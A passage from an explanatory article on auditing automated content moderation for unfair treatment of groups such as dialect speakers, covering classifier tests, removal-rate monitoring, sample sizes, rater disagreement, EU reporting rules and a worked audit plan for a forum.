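| Abuses an individual without attacking a protected group | 62% wrong | 34% wrong | 44% wrong |
| Hate speech with extra spaces in words | 8% wrong | 33% wrong | 25% wrong |

Llama 3 handled disguised spelling well but classified nearly every condemnation as hateful if it included a quotation. It would probably have removed the woman's post about the slur on the bus. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but engineers can use the test to find what to fix.

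Test sets in other languages still have few examples in some categories. In the Tamil tests of *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers languages of Southeast Asia, OpenAI's o3 recognised 88% of direct threats but only 25% of hateful slurs. All the slur scores are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests there were only eight examples, so o3 probably got two right. The 25% score is therefore weak evidence about how o3 handles Tamil slurs, though it is a good reason to write more examples.

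A public test can also end up in a model's training data, so a community should write some tests of its own and keep them private. Designers choose roughly how many examples of each kind to include in a test, so the results don't show how often the mistakes occur on a real platform.

### Monitoring for sudden changes

Audits and tests are occasional, so a new prompt or a faulty update could harm a group for weeks before the next check. Tracking each group's removal rate daily or weekly takes little effort and can reveal the problem sooner. If a group's rate normally stays around 6% and suddenly reaches 10%, someone should read a sample of the new removals. A spam attack may be the cause if the rate has risen for every group, but a software change is more likely if it has risen for only one.

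*FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that monitors the EU's public database of moderation decisions. In Google Play Store entries for December 2025, it compared the share of decisions that were automated for content in Italian, English and German. Moderation of German content became almost fully automated at weekends, presumably because fewer people were working. German users may therefore get worse decisions at weekends, but the tool can't check this without the moderated content.

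Monitoring detects changes, so it won't flag a system that has always misjudged a group. The removal rate can also stay stable while wrongful removals replace correct ones.

### Finding a group without recording who belongs to it

An audit needs only group averages, so the platform doesn't have to know any particular user's ethnicity or sexuality. It can sort posts by language or dialect, by topic, or by a community that users chose to join, such as a forum for Deaf people.

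Each of these is an imperfect substitute. Not everyone who posts in a Pride group is gay, and many gay people never post there. Including people outside the group in the sample usually makes a gap look smaller. If the software wrongly removes 6% of dialect posts and 2% of others, and a fifth of the "dialect" sample is really in the standard language, the audit will find a 5.2% wrongful removal rate for dialect posts instead of 6%. People who avoid the community may also have different experiences from those who join it, and a larger sample won't correct for that.

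Where these methods are too crude, users could volunteer the information to an outside auditor, who would report only group averages and then delete the individual records. Volunteers may be unusually unhappy with the platform, so the auditor should choose their posts at random rather than ask them to send in their worst experiences.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the legal basis for using sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk AI systems may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't achieve the purpose. A platform that relied on the same rule would therefore have to consider the less intrusive methods first. The digital-rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus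 analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. That concern is fair for a record of users' sexuality, which could do more harm if misused than the bias it was meant to reveal.

### Small groups and many comparisons

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) shows how little a small sample can establish. It compared a moderation system's mistakes on videos in Vietnamese, English and unknown languages. The system wrongly flagged two of 12 safe items in unknown languages (17%) and four of 46 in English (9%). A gap that size would matter, but the test had only an 11% chance of detecting it. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true rate of wrongful flags for unknown languages had been 45% to 50%.

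For a small group, the platform should combine several months of data and check every removal that affects the group instead of a sample. If there is still too little data, Agarwal and colleagues want the platform to report the result as "uninformative", which is much better than announcing that it found no bias.

Misjudgment is even harder to detect in overlapping groups. Suppose software wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts by Black transgender users, who write 5% of all Black users' posts, but only 2% of those by other Black users. The average for all Black users is 2.4%, which looks almost normal. Auditing every combination isn't feasible, since six yes-or-no characteristics produce 64 combinations, and checking 1,140 posts for each would mean labelling about 73,000. It makes more sense to audit a few combinations whose members have complained or for which the software failed a functional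 test.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 100 have a 92% chance. The Holm correction reduces this risk by ranking the results from lowest to highest p-value and applying a stricter threshold to each. With 20 comparisons, the first p-value must be below 0.05/20, the second below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. This requires a larger sample. Under the strictest threshold, telling 2% from 4% takes about 2,170 posts per group instead of 1,140. An auditor with a small budget can instead use the first round only to identify possible problems, then test the worst one again on new posts.

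### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A larger sample won't help if the people labelling it misunderstand the posts. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) found that ratings of identical comments differ by the rater's gender, race and sexuality. It argues that uneven participation in crowdsourced moderation leaves some groups less protected from comments they find toxic.

People who speak a dialect should judge whether posts in it were rightly removed, and members of a targeted group should help judge posts that attack them. But if each panel judges only posts involving its own group, a lenient panel could make the software look harsher than it is. The panels should also judge a shared set of perhaps 100 posts so that the auditor can see how their standards differ.

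The auditor also has to decide how many raters must find a removed post acceptable before its removal counts as wrongful. Shukla and colleagues found that the share of hateful messages AutoMod caught fell when they also counted messages that fewer raters considered offensive. Suppose three people judge each of 100 removed dialect posts. All three accept 30 of them, two of the three accept another 25, and only one accepts another 20. The share of wrongful removals is then 30% if all three must accept a post, 55% if two must, and 75% if one is enough. The auditor should publish all three figures. If the dialect group has a higher share of wrongful removals than the comparison group at every cut-off, the auditor doesn't need to settle which cut-off is right.

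It also helps to have the platform's own policy experts judge the same posts. If the experts call ten of the 100 removals wrong and a majority of the community panel calls 55 wrong, better software will probably fix the ten, but the other 45 reflect a disagreement about the rule.

### What EU rules require

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The indicators in the European Commission's template are accuracy, precision and recall, and the largest platforms must report them separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Micro and small companies are exempt from the basic reporting duty unless they run a very large platform.

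The template calls for platforms to describe how their error rates vary between groups, "such as demographic categories", only where possible, and it lists the wrongful-removal rate only as an example of a figure they may include. An outsider can calculate the number of wrong automated measures in a language by multiplying the number of measures by the share that were wrong. Converting that number to a rate also requires the number of posts in the language, which the template doesn't call for. Without it, a reader who compares precision in Maltese and German may make the same mistake as in the example of the fans and gardeners.

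Many groups don't appear in the figures. There is no entry for Romani, Arabic or Catalan, because they aren't official EU languages, and none for dialects. Attacks on Roma written in Slovak count towards the figures for Slovak. A violation that appears only in an image doesn't count towards any language.

Compliance with even these limited rules has been patchy. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages in their first harmonised reports. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content. A figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German speakers, so it can't show whether a platform misjudges one of those groups.

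The rules also leave "accuracy" open to interpretation, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. In the example with 5,000 removals each, a platform that calculated accuracy from appeals, as TikTok did in 2023, would report 96% for A and 98% for B, although the true figures are 80% and 60%. The template does require platforms to explain their method, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

### A plan for one forum

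Take the knitting forum whose earlier moderators disliked a regional dialect. Suppose it now gets 30,000 posts a month, including 3,000 on a board where members write in that dialect, and software removes most of the rule-breaking posts. The forum can use the board to identify dialect posts, so it needs no list of who speaks the dialect. Six volunteers could monitor it as follows:

1. Keep every removed post for six months, along with the rule, the score and the version of the software.
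2. Count removals on the dialect board each week. If it normally loses 6% of about 690 posts, the usual number is 41. Chance alone would push the number above 60 only about once a decade, so a moderator should investigate any week that exceeds it.
3. Before changing the software or a rule, run 100 pairs of posts in the dialect and the standard language, plus examples from past appeals. If the new version removes only the dialect post in 12 pairs and only the standard one in two, delay the change.
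4. Every three months, draw 200 removed posts from the dialect board and 200 from the rest of the forum. Three people judge each post without seeing the software's reason or score. At a minute per judgment, this takes each volunteer a little over three hours.
5. Have the volunteers also read 200 posts that users reported and the software left up, and 200 random posts that nobody reported. This is too few for a precise missed-violation rate, but it may reveal insults that the software doesn't recognise.

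Suppose the quarterly audit finds that 90 of the 200 sampled dialect removals were wrong, as were 40 of the 200 sampled from elsewhere. The software removed 540 dialect posts and 3,060 others that quarter, so it wrongly removed about 243 dialect posts and 612 others. That is 2.7% of all posts on the dialect board and 0.8% of those elsewhere. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is probably between 2.3% and 3.1% on the dialect board and between 0.5% and 1.0% elsewhere, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

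If 5% of the wrongly treated dialect speakers had appealed, compared with 20% of other wrongly treated users, the forum would have seen about 12 successful appeals from the dialect board and 122 from everyone else. Per post, the dialect speakers would have seemed to be treated slightly better than everyone else.

The moderators should agree in advance how to respond to a gap like this. They could send all removals on the dialect board to a person who reads the dialect, restore the 90 posts, recheck the other 340 dialect removals from that quarter and correct the past cases that the software relies on. They should then tell the members what they found and repeat the audit three months later.
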